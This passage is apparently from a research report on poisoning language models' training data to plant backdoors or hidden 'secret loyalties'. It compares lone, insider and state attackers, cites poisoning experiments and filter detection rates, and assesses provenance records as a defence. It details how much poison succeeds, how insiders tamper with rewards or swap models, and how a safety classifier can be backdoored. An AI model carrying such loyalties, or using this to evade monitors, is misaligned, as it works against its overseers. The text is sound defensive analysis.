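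Reading the data worked much better. A person who checked the top-rated conversations would have found poison in every mixture, and one example of an assistant encouraging political violence would be enough to start an investigation. But the numbers are tiny, and the poison was blatant. The method also depends on there being a lot of poison. When 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only a few hundred in a million are poisoned, the sample would probably miss them all, as would spot checks on a supplier's data.

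For comparison, the researchers gave the same kind of model an ordinary backdoor that made it write "I love" and the politician's name after a fixed sentence. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training samples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. This is the best evidence so far that teaching a model a goal takes more poisoned data than teaching it a fixed response to a trigger. But it is only one comparison, and the researchers did not look for the smallest dataset that would produce the loyalty.

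### Insiders who poison data or rewards

In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) at LASR Labs, a London research programme, studied attackers who work inside an AI company and know its defences. The attackers had to hide their poison in a training run whose legitimate purpose was to make Gemma-3-12B give shorter answers. They secretly aimed to make the model favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom, which is far simpler than a loyalty.

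In one attack, the insider poisoned demonstrations much as in Phantom Transfer. In the other, the insider tampered with the rewards in reinforcement learning. One grader rewarded short answers, and another gave +1 for praising the target, −1 for criticising it and 0 for not mentioning it. The insider also added prompts that made the target likely to come up.

The reward attack succeeded when 25% of the 500 prompts were poisoned, while the demonstration attack needed about 75% of 10,000 examples. Few outsiders could supply that much of a dataset, but an employee who prepares it could.

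The researchers tried filtering the data with a language model that looked for suspicious themes, a count of unusually common words, and a comparison of each sample's meaning with clean data. These filters caught 2% to 16% of the poisoned demonstrations, roughly what removing 10% of the data at random would achieve. Against the reward attack, the comparison of meanings caught 68% of the added prompts about turkeys but only 6% to 11% of those about the UK. Prompts about turkeys stand out because ordinary data rarely mentions them. A real principal would probably be a government or a famous person, and prompts about them would be harder to spot because ordinary data mentions them often.

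Stricter filters can also flag a lot of harmless data. When the researchers set the word-count filter to flag 10% of clean data, it flagged 77.6% of a harmless dataset used to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

An insider could also poison the program that monitors the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples put a backdoor in a safety classifier without weakening it enough for testers to notice. Someone who couldn't slip 60,000 conversations into the main training data could still carry out this attack.

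### What each attacker has to work with

RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five levels of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | No access |
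| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
| 3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million (much less for an insider) | Criminal infrastructure, or inside access |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | State resources |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

RAND designed these levels for the theft of model weights and left out data poisoning. The levels describe attackers' resources, not their chance of poisoning a model. Insiders share level 3 with criminal gangs only because defending against either takes a similar investment.

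A lone actor belongs at level 1 or 2 and a state at level 4 or 5. Money and staff are only part of the difference:

| | Lone actor | Insider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | A few accounts, or none on open comment forms | One, and it is genuine | Many, some maintained for years |
| Knowledge of the pipeline | Whatever developers publish | Direct, though perhaps of one part only | Stolen, or supplied by a recruit |
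| Inside access | None | Yes | By hacking or recruitment |
| Testing against defences | On public filters and small models | Perhaps on the real filters and audits | On a close copy, or on the real ones through a recruit |

The ability to test poison against the developer's own checks may matter most. Davidson warns that an attacker who can do this repeatedly might have a very strong advantage. A company can reduce this risk by splitting knowledge of its filters between teams, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that this slows the work and gives a few people unusual power.

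### The case that one person is enough

A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, and anyone can publish them for very little money through a lapsed domain or an open comment form. A lone actor could therefore afford the attack on a level 1 budget. They would also have no accomplice who might talk, and text they put on the open web can reach every developer that uses it.

Banerjee and Aarne give a real example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They write that DeepSeek later trained its R1 model on the text, and that users could then get around the model's safeguards. Their source is not independent, because Pliny co-wrote it.

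This argument is convincing for simple aims, such as making a model malfunction after a trigger or repeat a false story that nobody else covers. A lone actor who wants to get around safeguards can also deliver the trigger easily, by typing it into a chatbot. But it is uncertain how often such a backdoor would survive post-training.

### The case that only insiders and states matter

Banerjee and Aarne describe outside poisoning as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the data gets through the filters or has the intended effect. In their example, an attack needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

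If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who submits 250,000 can still get 250 through. Even excellent filters are therefore not enough, but needing 250,000 documents instead of 250 is a serious obstacle for one person. An insider who knows how to get past the filter could again need only 250.

Planting a hidden loyalty would be even harder. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, a lone actor would have to post about 1.2 million comments to get 48,000 into a dataset, and a comment is too short to hold one of Lamerton and Roger's conversations anyway. Even an ordinary contractor at a data supplier, writing 20 conversations a day, would need 3,000 working days, or about 12 years, to write 60,000.

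An employee who can add a whole dataset could add 60,000 poisoned conversations in an afternoon. That would be 2.8% of a collection the size of Olmo 3's 2.15 million demonstrations, slightly below the lowest share that Lamerton and Roger tested. Their monitoring results suggest that a developer who read even a small sample would have a good chance of finding the poisoned conversations, so the employee would also need subtler data or some control over the checks.

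| Attacker's goal | Who could plausibly achieve it |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, or a false story on an obscure subject | A lone actor |
| A backdoor planted through post-training data | A contractor or other insider, with a few hundred samples |
| A narrow loyalty like the one in the experiment | An employee who controls whole datasets, or a state with such a recruit |
| A loyalty that plans and spreads to later models | Nobody has shown that it is possible, but an insider or a state seems most likely |

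Senior executives are in some respects the most worrying insiders, because they can override security rules and present unusual access as a business need. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that access controls on training systems apply to executives too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) ranks company leaders alongside states as the greatest concern. Junior engineers have less authority, but they often handle the data directly and attract less attention.

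### One insider or a thousand websites

A state can afford to run a thousand websites, but one well-placed employee at the company training the model may be more useful to it. The employee can add data after the filters have run, choose the training stage in which it is used, and see whether the attack worked. The state also needs only one identity, which it doesn't have to fake. Text from the thousand websites must all pass the same filters, and the sites' operators learn almost nothing about what happens to it.

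The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also put human intelligence at the top of their list of threats. This includes bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs. The experts were considering the theft of research ideas, but the same methods could put someone in charge of a dataset.

The websites have advantages too. They can affect several developers at once, while an employee usually reaches one. They are also easier for a state to disown, since an arrested employee may tell investigators who did the recruiting. This matters if, as Banerjee and Aarne believe, diplomatic costs and retaliation are the main restraints on states. An employee of a shared data supplier would combine wide reach with inside access, but might know less about each developer's checks.

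A state could also combine inside access with poisoning from outside. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal several engineers' login details and use them to work out how the company filters its data. They then flood public code repositories with text designed to pass those filters. Because the poisoned text comes from public sources, nobody has to tamper with the company's own datasets.

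### Tamper-proof records of training data

A tamper-proof provenance record lists everything that goes into training in a form that nobody can quietly change later. One common design links the entries with hashes:

code for entry n = hash(code for entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

Changing an old entry in the record changes its hash and every hash after it. An insider who controls the record could recalculate them all, so someone independent has to keep a copy of the latest hash. Each entry should also contain a hash of the training data, and the developer has to compare these data hashes with the data that the training program reads.

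Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing files so that they can't be altered once written, requiring several people to approve any change, and logging every filter and edit. For web pages, the record should include the address and date.

| How the poison gets in | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| An employee slips unrecorded files into a training run | Data with no matching entry |
| An employee alters a dataset after review | A hash that no longer matches |
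| An employee adds a poisoned dataset through the normal process | A valid entry with the employee's name |
| A contractor writes poisoned demonstrations | A valid entry with the contractor's name |
| An outsider posts poison on a web page | The correct address and date |
| A poisoned generator writes the data | The correct model and version |

The record exposes only the first two attacks, because in the other four the poison comes through a properly recorded source and every entry is true. The names in the record might still deter an employee or a contractor, but they would hardly worry an outsider posting anonymously.

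Data records also can't stop someone from replacing the finished model with another. Davidson suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent this. If so, an insider could swap in a model trained elsewhere to be loyal, without poisoning any data. Companies can guard against this by checking a hash of the model's parameters before and during use.

Davidson wants companies to prevent swaps, audit their models and track all training data. A complete record would let auditors search the data again after training, when they may have a particular principal in mind. This search should work well on conversations as blatant as Lamerton and Roger's. It would be much less useful if an attacker used a half-trained copy of the model to design harmless-looking data that pushes the model towards a loyalty. Davidson therefore suggests that companies take extra care with data created during a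 training run and use it only after checking where it came from.
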